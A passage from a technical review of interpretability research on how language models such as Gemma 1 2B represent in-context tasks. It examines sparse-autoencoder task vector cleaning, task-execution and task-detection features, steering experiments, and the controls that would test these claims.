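| Gradient pursuit with 5 or 20 features | most of the original effect lost |

The team took its features from layer 12, which is within the range up to layer 14. A closer comparison at that layer used five values of $\lambda$ per task. Cleaning often lowered the loss more than the original vector did, and it could keep most of the effect with a third of the features. Gradient pursuit rarely improved on the original vector and almost always did worse than cleaning. The pattern was similar in other models.

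The comparison favors cleaning because cleaning is the only method in the table that uses the task loss, which is also the measure of success. Its advantage over gradient pursuit shows that a combination of a few dictionary features can perform the task and that geometric matching doesn't find it. Showing that sparse features are especially well suited to forming such a combination would require a comparison with other vectors fitted to the same loss.

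In Phi-3, cleaned vectors worked at much earlier layers than the original ones. However, the features that survived at those early layers were much harder to interpret, so cleaning improved the loss there without giving a better explanation.

The team also tested transfer to whole sentences by applying the English-to-Spanish vector, made from single words, to sentence pairs from a public translation corpus. The loss was 18.125 with the original vector and 14.68 with the cleaned one. If these are losses for entire sentences, cleaning made the reference translation about 31 times as probable, though its probability was still below one in two million. Such low probabilities are normal for a sentence, since many other translations are acceptable. Without the unsteered model's loss for comparison, it is hard to tell how useful either vector was. The result is still evidence against the worry that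 cleaning merely tunes the vector to the single words in its training pairs.

### Does cleaning explain the task vector or replace it?

Cleaning optimises performance on the task, so one would expect it to produce a vector that performs well even if the model normally does the task differently. The fitted weights might push the model towards opposites through a mechanism it never uses when it has demonstrations. Testing on 24 new pairs rules out memorised answers, but a vector built from scratch could also work on new words.

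It is now clear how far optimisation can get by itself. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, trained task vectors directly by gradient descent on the same kind of loss, with no sparse autoencoder and no demonstrations in the prompt. They tested the vectors on seven datasets, including antonyms and capitals, in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 32 layers. These are the average accuracies from adding one vector at layer 16:

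| Vector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Task vector extracted by the method of Hendel and colleagues | 37.80% |
| Function vector | 37.30% |
| Trained vector | 83.49% |

Ordinary in-context learning with eight demonstrations reached slightly under 80%. The trained vectors beat the extracted ones at every layer and did particularly well at early layers. The two most striking properties of cleaned vectors, outperforming the original and working earlier in the model, can therefore arise without a dictionary of features. They may simply result from optimising a vector for a task.

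The team conceded at the outset that cleaning resembles fine-tuning, and they rated its faithfulness to the original behaviour or task vector as low. But they noted that the search is confined to a small space and that the penalty encourages sparsity. Yang and colleagues could freely set all 4,096 numbers in their vector, whereas a cleaned vector ends up with about ten weights on features the encoder had already found in the real task vector. Cleaning therefore leaves much less room for a new solution, though fitting those weights to the loss can still exaggerate whatever happens to help.

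To test whether a cleaned task vector works through the model's normal processing, the team cleaned a task vector at layer 4 of Phi-3, inserted it there, and examined the residual stream at layer 18. The residual stream shared many features with the ordinary layer-18 task vector, and the team reports that the task-related ones had become relatively stronger. If the cleaned vector bypassed normal processing, the layer-18 activations should look unlike a task vector.

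Fifteen features appear in both published lists of the 25 strongest features. Assuming that the lists are in order of strength, feature 21885, which the team had linked to antonyms because it is active on the riddle-like line "I run around the city, but I never move", rises from 24th place to 14th. But feature 47882, which is active on code that defines "likes" and then "hates", is in 14th place in the first list and missing from the second. The dense and repeated-pattern features could also appear in both lists for any two tasks. A list for an unrelated task would have shown how much of the overlap concerns antonyms.

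A deeper problem with the layer-4 check is that a vector produced by optimisation alone can pass a similar test. When Yang and colleagues inserted trained vectors at an early layer on a sentiment task, the activations in later layers moved towards those of a prompt with demonstrations. The early vectors decoded directly to unrelated words, but later layers rotated them towards words that belonged to the task. This fits the task vector cleaning results well, including the unreadable features at early layers. It suggests that a cleaned layer-4 vector does engage the later layers in the usual way, but leaves open whether anything like it exists at layer 4 when the model processes demonstrations.

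The team also raised the possibility of an interpretability illusion, which can affect any method that searches for a direction with a desired effect. The direction it finds may combine two components. One varies with the task in real prompts, but later layers ignore it. The other strongly affects the output, but normally stays the same whatever the task. The combined direction appears to both represent the task and cause the behaviour, even though neither component does both.

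Cleaning has some protection against this illusion, because a feature that is never active on a task's arrows should not be on the encoder's shortlist. But as Mayne and colleagues found with steering vectors, an encoder can activate features that are rarely active on the underlying prompts. The evidence for a cleaned feature also has the same weakness as the illusion. The texts on which the feature is active show a correlation, and the fall in loss shows an effect, but these could come from different parts of the same direction.

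To check for the illusion, the team proposed picking the interpretable features by hand, tuning only their weights, and measuring the loss of the resulting vector. If this vector did as well as the fully cleaned one, the interpretable features would be sufficient, and the result could not be due to a few odd features selected by the optimiser. The damage from removing the dense features suggests that the vector might do somewhat worse, although retuning the remaining weights could undo part of that damage. Even a clear success would not answer the main objection, because the weights would still be fitted to the task. Evidence that the model relies on these features has to come from prompts with demonstrations, where researchers can measure or remove the features without optimising anything.

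### Random directions as a control

It is also unclear whether the learned dictionary contributes anything, because random directions might yield a usable sparse combination too, given tens of thousands to choose from and a loss to optimise. A control would replace each $d_i$ with a random direction of the same length, start from those that best match the task vector, run the same optimisation, and compare the losses at equal numbers of active features. Kharlapenko and colleagues do not include this control among their baselines, and nobody else appears to have published it for cleaning. The failed random start does not answer this question, because it randomised the weights but kept the learned directions.

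In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give good reason to want this control. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some parts held at or near random values. If the usual tests detect meaningful features, these SAEs should do far worse than normal ones. In the mildest version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This version scored 0.87 on an automated interpretability test, against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE, and 0.73 on causal editing, against 0.72.

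The causal editing test is the closest to cleaning. It swaps feature values between two inputs, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. An optimiser chooses which features to swap, much as cleaning selects which ones to keep. Because an optimiser makes this choice, an SAE with nearly random directions can do well on this kind of test.

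Even a nearly frozen direction, with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point, can have 36% of its squared length in directions that training chose. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the score on causal editing fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for trained SAEs at the same sparsity levels. The random directions did respectably, but the learned ones were clearly better. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

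Other comparisons favour learned features more strongly. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), a random encoder with the same number of features and a similar average sparsity was clearly worse at matching terms than both the SAE and the model's activations used directly. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) reports that directions from all 15 of its SAEs steered the model better than a random direction of equal length, but 13 of the 15 did worse than a much simpler direction, the difference between two average activations. Neither study fitted the random directions to a task, so neither shows how well they would do after cleaning.

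Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026) ran the nearest experiment on task vectors in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*. They split task vectors for classification tasks, such as labelling a film review as positive or negative, into three parts. One part favours all the candidate labels over other words, another favours the correct label over its rivals, and a residual contains the rest. They then searched for better weights on the first two parts and left the residual unchanged. As a control, they split the same vectors along random directions and ran the same search.

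Reweighting along random directions also improved the task vectors in some cases. The meaningful directions gave clearly larger gains than random ones for vectors made from written instructions, but the difference was smaller for vectors made from demonstrations, which are the kind that cleaning decomposes. Random directions also did better on these vectors when they could overlap with the meaningful ones, so some of their gains may have come from accidental overlap. Horiba and colleagues adjusted only two weights and kept most of the original vector, whereas cleaning rebuilds the vector from the dictionary, which is probably much harder to do with random directions. Still, their result means that better performance after optimisation is weak evidence that the directions are meaningful.

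The output vectors of the model's MLP neurons could serve as a useful non-random control dictionary in a cleaning run. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so this dictionary requires no SAE training. Some researchers questioned in 2026 whether a learned dictionary is necessary at all. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can understand most individual neurons directly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do.

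## Task-execution features: steering Gemma 1 2B with one feature at a time

Cleaning left a short list of features for each task at layer 12 of Gemma 1 2B. Kharlapenko and colleagues read the texts that activate these features and found a recurring type, which they call task-execution features. These features are active on ordinary text that contains an instance of the task, and their activation peaks on the token just before the one that completes the instance. For example, an antonym feature is active on "and" in the phrase "hot and cold".

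The feature activates on "and", before the model reaches "cold", so it must depend on "hot" and the earlier context, which make an opposite likely to follow. The model is in the same position when it processes an arrow token, which may be why features learned from web text also activate in prompts made of word pairs and arrows.

### Texts and token positions

The table lists six execution features with fragments of web text that activate them. The last column shows the token just before the task is complete, where an execution feature's activation peaks by definition.

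| Feature | Label | Example text | Token before completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11618 | antonyms | "both tropical and temperate waters" | "and" |
| 5579 | translation to English | "joie de vivre (joy of life)" | the opening bracket |
| 26987 | English to a foreign language | "Four-Tails (四尾, Yonbi)" | the opening bracket |
| 15554 | "-ing" form comes next | "by using our search feature" | "by" |
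| 13458 | a person's occupation | "Poet and critic", after a name and a comma | the comma |
| 850 | city or country | "Li Na of China" | "of" |

The labels fit most, but not all, of the published texts. The antonym feature is active on "life and death", but also on "fresh and traditional" and "import and domestic", so "a contrasting term comes next" may describe it better. The texts for feature 5579 include foreign words followed by a gloss, such as "jihad, or struggle", but also "karma (good and bad)", where the brackets contain no translation. Feature 26987 is active on Dutch website text that translates nothing, which suggests that it partly means "foreign text comes next". According to the paper, how readable a feature is depends on the width of the SAE and on how often the SAE's training text contains something like the task.

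To see where the features are active in prompts with demonstrations, the team added up each feature's activations on all tokens of one type and divided by the feature's total:

$$\text{share}(i, r) = \frac{\sum_{p \in r} f_i(x_p)}{\sum_{p} f_i(x_p)}$$

Here $f_i(x_p)$ is the activation of feature $i$ at position $p$, and $r$ is a token type. These are the averages over all tasks:

| Token type | Share of activation |
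|---|---|
| arrow | 89.80% |
| output | 6.46% |
| input | 3.2% |
| newline | 0.54% |
| prompt | 0.00% |

A prompt has about as many arrows as inputs, outputs or newlines, so the shares are comparable. A feature that was equally active everywhere would have a share of about a quarter on each of these four token types. Execution features are about 14 times as active on arrows as on outputs, and about 28 times as active on arrows as on inputs. Their high activity on arrows is expected, because the team took them from vectors averaged over arrow tokens. The low shares elsewhere are more informative, since nothing in the extraction prevented the features from being active there. The five shares add up to 100%, so the calculation apparently leaves out the "extra" tokens.

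### The steering experiment

To test whether these features affect the output, the team steered the model with one at a time:

1. Write a zero-shot prompt, such as "fast →" after the usual instruction.
2. At layer 12, add 15 times the feature's direction to the residual stream at the arrow, so that $x$ becomes $x + 15\,d_i$.
3. Measure the task loss on the output, averaged over 32 random pairs.
4. Compare it with the loss on the same prompts without steering.
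5. Repeat this for every combination of task and feature.

The team chose the scale of 15 from preliminary runs with hand-picked execution features, then used it for all features. Using one scale makes the comparison simple, but it may disadvantage other kinds of features, which could need a different strength. Steering at 15 also leaves open how the model uses an execution feature at its ordinary strength, which may be well below 15.

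Steering with one feature lowered the loss on related tasks, though it recovered only part of the full task vector's effect. The team reports the result as a heatmap, with a score for each task and feature. In the preprint, the appendix defines the score as a ratio of losses:

$$M(t, i) = \frac{L_{\text{steered}}}{L_{\text{zero}}}$$

This conflicts with the main text, where higher scores are better. A helpful feature lowers the loss and therefore the ratio. Taken literally, the processing that follows would give the best feature for each task a score of 0 and the worst a score of 1. The team may have meant the relative improvement, $1 - M$, but the first processing step caps the score at 1, and an improvement can never exceed 1 anyway. All the steps make sense if the team capped the ratio and reversed the scale afterwards. With $M' = \min(M, 1)$, the score before any filtering is then

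$$S(t, i) = \frac{\max_j M'(t, j) - M'(t, i)}{\max_j M'(t, j) - \min_j M'(t, j)}$$

where $j$ runs over all the features tested. The best feature for each task gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The team then set scores below 0.2 to zero and dropped features with a weak effect on every task.

### What the heatmap's processing hides

An example with invented numbers shows how much these steps can change the results. Suppose the loss without steering is 5.0 on each of two tasks, and there are three features.

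| Feature | Loss on task 1 | Score on task 1 | Loss on task 2 | Score on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | 1 | 4.95 | 0 |
| Q | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 1 |
| R | 15.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |

Feature Q lowers the loss by 10% on both tasks, but it looks specific to task 2 in the heatmap. On task 1, P lowers the loss much more, so Q's rescaled score is only 0.17, which the 0.2 cutoff sets to zero. On task 2, no other feature helps, so the same 10% improvement gets the highest possible score. Rescaling within each task gives every task a feature with a score of 1, even if its best feature barely helps.

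Feature R triples the loss on task 1 but gets the same score as a feature that does nothing, because capping the ratio removes all harmful effects from the score. In the team's first run of the real experiment, in 2024 at a scale of 20, some features increased the loss on unrelated tasks by as much as 350%. Such harm may still be consistent with a task-specific feature, since one that promotes foreign words should make the model worse at naming capitals in English. The added vector could also just be disrupting the model, and we can't tell which explanation is right from a score of zero.

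Rescaling also subtracts any benefit common to all the features. If every feature lowered the loss on a task by at least 10%, perhaps because any steering at the arrow token makes the model answer with a single word, the heatmap would not show that shared reduction.

The last step removes weak features, so the finding that most features boost exactly one task applies only to a selected group. A version of the heatmap without rescaling and clipping gives a better idea of the whole list. It shows that a task vector generally contains just a few features that boost its own task, while the others have much weaker and less specific effects. Even this version includes only features that survived cleaning, so how an arbitrary feature from the dictionary would score at the same scale is unknown.

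### How well the tasks separate

Despite the processing, the heatmap is good evidence that the features are task-specific. Cleaning for antonyms doesn't measure the loss on capitals or plurals, so it didn't select for the scores on those tasks. Most features with a strong effect on one task had little effect on unrelated ones. If adding any large vector at the arrow lowered the loss, the antonym feature should help with capitals too. The heatmap is weaker evidence that the features help their own tasks, because cleaning kept them for lowering the loss on those tasks, which almost guaranteed an improvement there.

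The control covers only prompts of one format. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, a 2026 study of Gemma 2 2B, uses more varied prompts. It draws the examples for each in-context task from 1,000 prompt families, which helps separate features for a reusable operation from features tied to incidental tokens.

Translation is the main exception to the separation, perhaps because the three tasks that translate from English into French, Spanish or Italian share feature 26987, "English to a foreign language". This feature does not specify which language, so the cleaned vectors for these tasks also contain features that are active on foreign text, which the team believes encode the target language. This requires at least some of them to distinguish between languages. In Phi-3, one feature in the English-to-French vector was active on a French sentence about copper and vanadium,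 which is compatible with it being a feature for French.

According to the preprint, the tasks that share this generic feature translate *to* English, which is probably a slip. In the 2024 experiments, the translations from English shared it, and the example texts support this, since foreign words follow the point where the feature is active. Translation into English, where the target language is always the same, has its own execution feature, 5579.

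Feature 26987 can lower the loss on a translation task without specifying the target language. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct French word has a probability of 0.1% before steering. Steering then gives foreign words a total probability of 50%, divided equally among French, Spanish and Italian, and half of the French share falls on the correct word. This raises the correct word's probability to about 8% and lowers the loss from 6.9 to 2.5. The feature would score equally well on all three translation tasks, even though it makes none of the three languages more likely than the others. The positive steering results are all reported as losses, so they don't measure how often a single feature makes the correct answer the most likely one.

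The occupation feature, 13458, also lowers the loss on several tasks that go from a person to one of the person's properties. This suggested to the team that its role is broader than recalling a profession. In its example texts, a name and a comma precede a job title, so the feature might mean "a description of this person comes next", with an occupation being the most common description in that position on the web. This reading would explain why the feature helps with other facts about people, but it is based on only a handful of texts.

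### "Past tense next" or "present to past"?

A task such as "walk → walked" maps one form of a verb to another. The feature that Kharlapenko and colleagues found for this task is most active on tokens where a past-tense verb is expected next, whether or not the present form appears nearby. They concluded that "predict past simple next" describes the feature better than "present simple to past simple". The "-ing" feature is similar, as in the phrase "by using our search feature", which contains "using" but no earlier "use" for the model to convert.

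The team itself raises the objection that the texts may have limited what the search could find. Web pages rarely list verbs next to their past forms, so a search through FineWeb might turn up only ordinary sentences even if the feature responded more strongly to such pairs.

A feature for "past tense next" could solve the task with help from the rest of the model. After "walk →", the model probably already favors words related to "walk". Making past-tense verbs more likely would then be enough to put "walked" ahead of both "walking" and "opened".

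Both descriptions predict the same result on a list of word pairs, so the steering experiment cannot distinguish them, but ordinary sentences could. After "She unlocked the gate and", steering with a "past tense next" feature should promote many past-tense verbs, such as "entered" or "waited". A present-to-past feature would have nothing to convert there, so steering with it should have little effect or favor the past form of a verb already in the text.

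Antonyms are harder to reduce to a type of output. "Slow" and "red" are both adjectives, so a feature that only promoted adjectives would not favor "slow" over "red" after "fast". Similarly, in the word-list test of Todd and colleagues, promoting likely output words preserved much of the accuracy on capitals but almost none on antonyms. The texts for feature 11618 also contain both halves of each contrast. Some execution features may therefore represent a relation between input and output, while others represent only a kind of output, and the heatmap scores success the same way for both.

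In either case, the name "task-execution feature" slightly overstates what these features do. The preprint describes them as implementing the tasks, but adding one fixed direction cannot by itself supply the opposite of every word. Layers after the twelfth have to combine the direction with the query and find the answer. In 2024 the team listed as an open question how task features influence this later processing, and steering with the features does not answer it.

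### Negative steering

The team also tried the reverse, subtracting features from prompts that contain demonstrations. If the model relies on the antonym feature to give antonyms, subtracting it should make the model worse at that task and leave its performance on other tasks mostly intact.

The team tested every feature from the cleaned vectors of all the tasks. For each task, it used 16 prompts with 32 examples each and subtracted a multiple of the feature's direction at every arrow at once. It measured accuracy over all pairs in the batch rather than loss, because an overly large vector can raise the loss indefinitely, while accuracy cannot fall below zero. No single scale suited all the features this time, so the team tried several between 1 and 30 for each feature, chose one that reduced accuracy by at least 0.1 on at least one task, and used it for all the tasks.

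| | Positive steering | Negative steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | zero-shot | 32 examples each |
| Where the vector goes | the single arrow | all arrows at once |
| Scale | 15 for every feature | chosen per feature, from 1 to 30 |
| Measure | task loss | accuracy |
| Task specificity | high for the strongest features | much lower |

Some execution features had the expected effect, but the results separated the tasks far less clearly than positive steering did. Features with no particular connection to any task also did substantial damage.

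The rule for choosing the scale probably explains some of this, because it selects a strength at which a feature damages something, even if the feature has nothing to do with any task. A generic feature with no effect at a scale of 5 could still get a scale of 25, where almost any direction might disrupt the model. Subtracting random directions under the same rule would show how much of the damage comes from strength alone, but the experiment has no such control.

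Subtracting a feature also differs from ablating it. If an antonym feature has an activation of 4 at an arrow and the scale is 15, ablation would set the activation to 0, while subtraction pushes the residual stream to about −11 along that direction. The SAE cannot represent that value, and the model may rarely produce it, so the resulting errors don't necessarily mean that the model was using the feature. Feature directions also overlap, as Mayne and colleagues found with steering vectors, so subtracting one feature can act like adding another that points the opposite way. The intervention also applies to every arrow, so later positions can pick up altered information from all the earlier arrows.

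The result may also reflect how the model processes these prompts. A prompt with 32 examples contains a long repeated pattern, and every task may depend on features that track it. Subtracting one of these features would then cause general damage. The model may also have several features for the same task. The team often saw multiple competing execution features and relates this to the tendency of language models to compensate for damage. If a second antonym feature can take over, subtracting the first will have little effect on antonyms even if the model normally uses it. Neither issue arises in the same way in a zero-shot prompt, because there is no pattern to disrupt and one added feature may be enough to indicate the task.

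### Inducing a task and relying on a feature

In the abstract of the published paper, Kharlapenko and colleagues claim that these features encode the model's knowledge of which task to execute, and that their directions causally induce the task zero-shot. Positive steering supports the second claim reasonably well, though "induce" here means lowering the loss. The first claim is about what the model does when it has demonstrations. Negative steering tested that claim more directly, but the low specificity leaves it with much weaker support.

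A large drop in accuracy would not have been enough either. Breaking any part of the model that all tasks need will damage antonyms, so the drop has to be compared with the effect of removing parts associated with other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, turn this comparison into a number. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after removing the parts that matter for task $B$. The specificity gap for task $A$ among $n$ tasks is

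$$\text{gap}(A) = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

One study examined six tasks, none of them about task vectors, in five models and looked for the attention heads and MLP blocks most important to each task. Removing these usually hurt accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size and type. But the specificity gap was only 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding the important parts and 5.4 with another. Although the tasks needed these parts, identifying them explained little about any one task, because different tasks mostly depended on the same MLP blocks. Sets of individual neurons were much more specific, so a small gap is not inevitable.

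A specificity gap for negative steering would help to interpret the heatmap, especially if compared with the gap for random directions. Setting an execution feature's activation to zero at the arrows of ordinary prompts would be even more informative, because it avoids having to choose a scale and doesn't produce abnormal negative values. Competing features could still hide the effect, so the test would have to remove groups of these features together. The authors concluded from negative steering that steering alone may be insufficient, and turned to circuit analysis. In that analysis, ablating the most important features for one task mostly damaged that task and closely related ones.

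## Task-detection features: what responds to a completed demonstration

An execution feature is active just before the model answers, so the information about which task to perform has to come from earlier in the prompt. Kharlapenko and colleagues found a likely source by using circuit analysis to estimate how much each feature contributes to the model's performance on prompts with demonstrations. Some features with large contributions were active on the outputs of demonstrations, such as "cold" in "hot → cold". They named these task-detection features.

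In ordinary text, a detection feature activates on the token that completes an instance of a task, one token after an execution feature does. At "cold" in "hot and cold", the model could in principle detect that the two words are opposites, while at "and" it can only predict that an opposite will follow.

### Steering at a dummy pair

To extract these features directly, the team adapted task vector cleaning. A zero-shot prompt contains no completed pair, so they put a meaningless one before the query:

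```
Follow the pattern:
X → Y
fast →
```

The procedure then has four steps:

1. Average the residual stream at the output tokens of prompts with real demonstrations.
2. Add this vector to the residual stream at "Y", in the same layer.
3. Measure the loss on the answer to the query, here "slow".
4. Clean the vector by adjusting its feature weights to lower that loss.

Because "Y" comes before the query, a vector added there can affect the answer only if attention carries information from "Y" to a later position. Execution features don't need this step because the team adds them at the arrow, where the model predicts the answer. Steering at "Y" worked best in layers 10 and 11 and had less effect in later layers. This makes sense if the information has to reach the arrow by about layer 12, where task vectors work best. The team chose layer 11 because it directly precedes the layer with the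 execution features.

Cleaning made more difference at output tokens than at the arrow. The team reported in 2024 that vectors averaged from output tokens usually don't work without cleaning but often do after it.

The average may contain too little task information relative to everything else output tokens have in common. The dummy prompt also has only one completed pair, so one vector has to replace the combined effect of many demonstrations. Cleaning would help with both problems by removing irrelevant features and strengthening the useful ones.

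It is also possible that cleaning creates most of the effect, since Yang and colleagues showed that optimisation can produce a working task vector without any demonstrations. At the arrow, the original vector worked before optimisation, which is independent evidence that the model represents the task there. That evidence is mostly missing for output tokens. The cleaned vectors still consist of features the encoder found in real outputs, but the evidence that the model uses these features comes more from the circuit analysis, where ablating them weakened the execution features.

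### Activity and steering effects

In prompts with demonstrations, detection features are active almost exclusively on outputs. Averaged over all tasks, output tokens account for 96.76% of their total activation, input tokens for 3.22% and newlines for 0.01%, with none on arrows or in the opening instruction. As with execution features, the highest share is partly due to which tokens were used for the extraction. That choice does not explain why detection features are inactive on arrows. Their inactivity there means that the model does not simply copy the detection feature to the arrow, where it answers.

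These shares do not establish that the features detect a task. In a list of countries and capitals, capital cities appear only as outputs, so a feature for capital cities would also have nearly all its activation on outputs. Antonyms would give a better test because "hot" and "cold" are the same kind of word. A feature for adjectives would be active on both, while a feature for completed opposites should be active only on "cold", which completes the pair. The shares are averaged over tasks, so they do not show the result for antonyms separately.

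The steering heatmap shows how the strongest detection feature for each task affects every task. Most of these features mainly help their own task, though some also help similar tasks. The team selected the features and rescaled the scores much as it did for execution features, so the low scores on other tasks are again better evidence than the high scores on a feature's own task.

However, features that respond to kinds of output could produce a similar heatmap, because most of the 23 tasks have different kinds of output. The person-to-language and location-to-language tasks are an exception. A feature that only recognised language names should help with both, and the team found that ablating the circuit for one affected the other.

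The method Hao, Gao and colleagues (2026) used in *PULSE* could help test whether a detection feature is more active on better demonstrations. For each of 64 queries, they compared 32 sets of demonstrations and looked for SAE features whose activity rose or fell with how much a set helped the model. On four classification datasets, choosing among sets with these features gave Gemma 2 2B an average accuracy 3.89 percentage points higher than choosing by plain similarity in feature space. But they averaged each feature's activity over the whole prompt, so the useful features could be active on inputs or arrows. Repeating the comparison on output tokens alone would test detection features directly.

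### Do the texts show a task or only a kind of output?

The team published texts for six detection features in Gemma 1 2B. The last column of the table below shows whether each text also contains a suitable input for the task.

| Feature | Label | Example text | Is there an input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11050 | antonyms | "Soluble Fiber and 3 grams of Insoluble Fiber" | yes |
| 31123 | translation to English | "Tres Fronteras (Three Borders)" | yes |
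| 7928 | switch from English to a foreign language | "Directed By Tom Grundy Es gibt noch keine Kommentare" | no, the German translates nothing |
| 8446 | "-ing" form | "by sending our help desk an email" | no |
| 11459 | country | "Bulgaria's president" | no |
| 26436 | journalist | "50 journalists gathered at Klosters" | no |

Only the first two seem to detect a relation between an input and an output. The other texts that activate the antonym feature also contain both halves of a contrast, such as "defensive positions and offensive positions". Feature 7928 responds to a change of language, which occurs in every English-to-French pair but also on any web page that mixes languages. The "-ing" and country features seem to require only the right kind of word.

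The country-to-capital task has a similar feature. The texts that activate it name capital cities without mentioning their countries. The team concluded that task features often represent a task broadly, as something like "predict the most appropriate capital in this context".

For many of these tasks, the model may only need to recognise the kind of output, just as "past tense next" may be enough for "walk → walked". It needs the relation between input and output only when two tasks share both their inputs and their kind of output. Among the 23 tasks, the clearest case is choosing the first, second or last element of a list, where any element could be the output of any of the three tasks. None of the six features in the table belongs to a list task.

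*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* also allows for such features. It finds a small group of features that recur across in-context tasks, and suggests that the others may reflect input structure, formatting or output type.

Steering at "Y" is also inconclusive. Adding a feature for capital cities there may just make the dummy pair resemble "X → Paris", a demonstration with a plausible output and a meaningless input. One baseline would be to write "X → Paris" in the prompt and add no vector. If this lowered the loss as much as steering did, the feature would contribute no more than an example output does.

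### When one task has several detection features

The journalist feature is the strongest detector for the person-to-profession task. It is narrower than the task, since it is active on "journalists" and "journalism" but presumably not on other professions. The team found that some tasks are detected by several such token-level features, and that no single feature represents the task before the execution features become active. They attribute this to the limited expressivity of their SAEs, which is plausible given how little text they trained them on.

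Alternatively, the model may not have a separate representation of "a profession has just appeared" at these tokens. Suppose that the direction for each profession is $d_k = p + w_k$, where $p$ is common to all professions and $w_k$ is specific to one. If attention at the arrow gives equal weight to $n$ outputs with different professions, it collects

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} d_k = p + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k .$$

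As an invented example, suppose $p$ has length 0.5 and the $w_k$ are orthogonal, each with length 1. At each output, the common part is half as long as the specific part. Averaging over 16 outputs shrinks the specific parts to a combined length of $1/\sqrt{16} = 0.25$ but leaves the common part at 0.5, so the common part is now twice as long. The task would become prominent only when the model combines the demonstrations, and a dictionary that described each output correctly might show only individual professions.

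A larger dictionary might not find $p$. The sparsity penalty is lower when "journalist" is represented by one feature than by a profession feature plus a journalist feature, and larger dictionaries often divide general features into narrower ones. A better way to look for $p$ would be without an SAE, for instance by training a linear classifier to recognise outputs that are professions and testing it on professions left out of its training data. If the classifier's direction also worked for steering at "Y", that would support the team's explanation.

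### Breaking the relation while keeping the kind of output

Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, tested what output tokens contribute in Gemma 2 2B on five tasks, without using features. At the last separator, where the model is about to answer, they replaced what attention reads from the demonstrations' outputs with activations from another prompt. This let them vary one property of that prompt at a time.

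| Source of the replacement | Result |
|---|---|
| Different pairs, valid for the same task | accuracy preserved |
| The right kinds of words, wrongly paired, such as "France" with "London" | failure on four tasks, over 90% of full accuracy kept on the fifth |
| Arbitrary words | accuracy largely destroyed |

For the fifth task, matching an athlete to a sport, the model apparently needs only the kinds of input and output. In the other four, which include countries and capitals, the outputs must also carry information about the relation. After the wrongly paired replacement, the model's wrong answers on the capitals task were often other capitals, so it still had information about the kind of output.

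If Gemma 1 2B works the same way, its output tokens contribute more than the capital-city detector. Other features, or the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, would have to encode the relation between country and capital. The name "task-detection feature" would then fit the antonym feature better than the capital-city one.

Tasks with arbitrary answers provide another test. In *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models' In-Context Learning* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024), LLaMA-7B had to answer 1 for strings of more than five characters and 0 for shorter ones, so the kind of output doesn't reveal the rule. The researchers took a prompt with random answers and replaced the activations at its answer tokens with those from a proper prompt. For strings made of the letters a and b, this gave 66% accuracy, compared with 78% for ordinary demonstrations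 and 50% for guessing. Inserting a single task vector at the end of the prompt gave 57%, or 61% when they averaged the vector over several prompts.

In the middle layers, removing information about string length from the answer tokens barely reduced accuracy, which suggests that these tokens held something more abstract than the lengths of the examples. The result also shows a limit of the dummy-pair method. One vector at "Y" may be unable to represent a rule that emerges only from several demonstrations together. On countries and capitals, the best layers for replacing the answer tokens came before the best layers for inserting a single task vector, just as detection comes before execution in Gemma 1 2B.

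### Label words as collectors of information

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, had already found that outputs play a special role in text classification. They studied GPT2-XL and GPT-J on four datasets, with tasks such as labelling a film review "Positive" or "Negative". They hypothesised that label words collect information from the demonstrations in early layers, and that the model takes that information from the label words in later layers.

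To test whether label words gather information from earlier text, researchers prevented them from attending to it. Doing this in the first five layers changed the models' answers substantially, while doing it in the last five, or to randomly chosen other words, had little effect. To test whether the final position then draws on the label words, they measured how well its attention to each one predicted the model's answer. In the later layers, the AUC-ROC score approached 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

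They also removed the demonstrations and kept only some of their text or stored activations. Accuracy is the average over the four datasets:

| What remains of the demonstrations | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 51.90% | 56.82% |
| Activations of label and formatting words | 45.04% | 55.59% |
| Text of label and formatting words | 38.77% | 40.83% |
| Activations of formatting words and random other words | 39.96% | 31.51% |
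| The same, using the best of 20 random selections | 41.72% | 52.34% |

The gap between the second and third rows is relevant to the question of task versus output type. Both versions include the labels and so give the model the possible answers. The stored activations work better because they also contain information passed to the label words from the reviews or questions before them. The last row is a reason for caution about GPT-J, where a well-chosen set of other words did nearly as well. Formatting words such as "Sentiment:" were also necessary, because without them the model ranked common words like "the" above the labels.

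Kharlapenko and colleagues consider Wang and colleagues' results perhaps the most similar to their own, and treat label words as the counterpart of detection features. In both cases information collects at the outputs of the demonstrations, but the information itself may differ. A detection feature should be active on every output of a task, because it represents what the demonstrations have in common. In classification, the model also has to distinguish "Positive" from "Negative", and the attention scores measure how it chooses between them. Wang and colleagues' results therefore support the idea that outputs collect information from their inputs, but give less support to the idea that each task has a single feature.

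### Readable task information and usable task information

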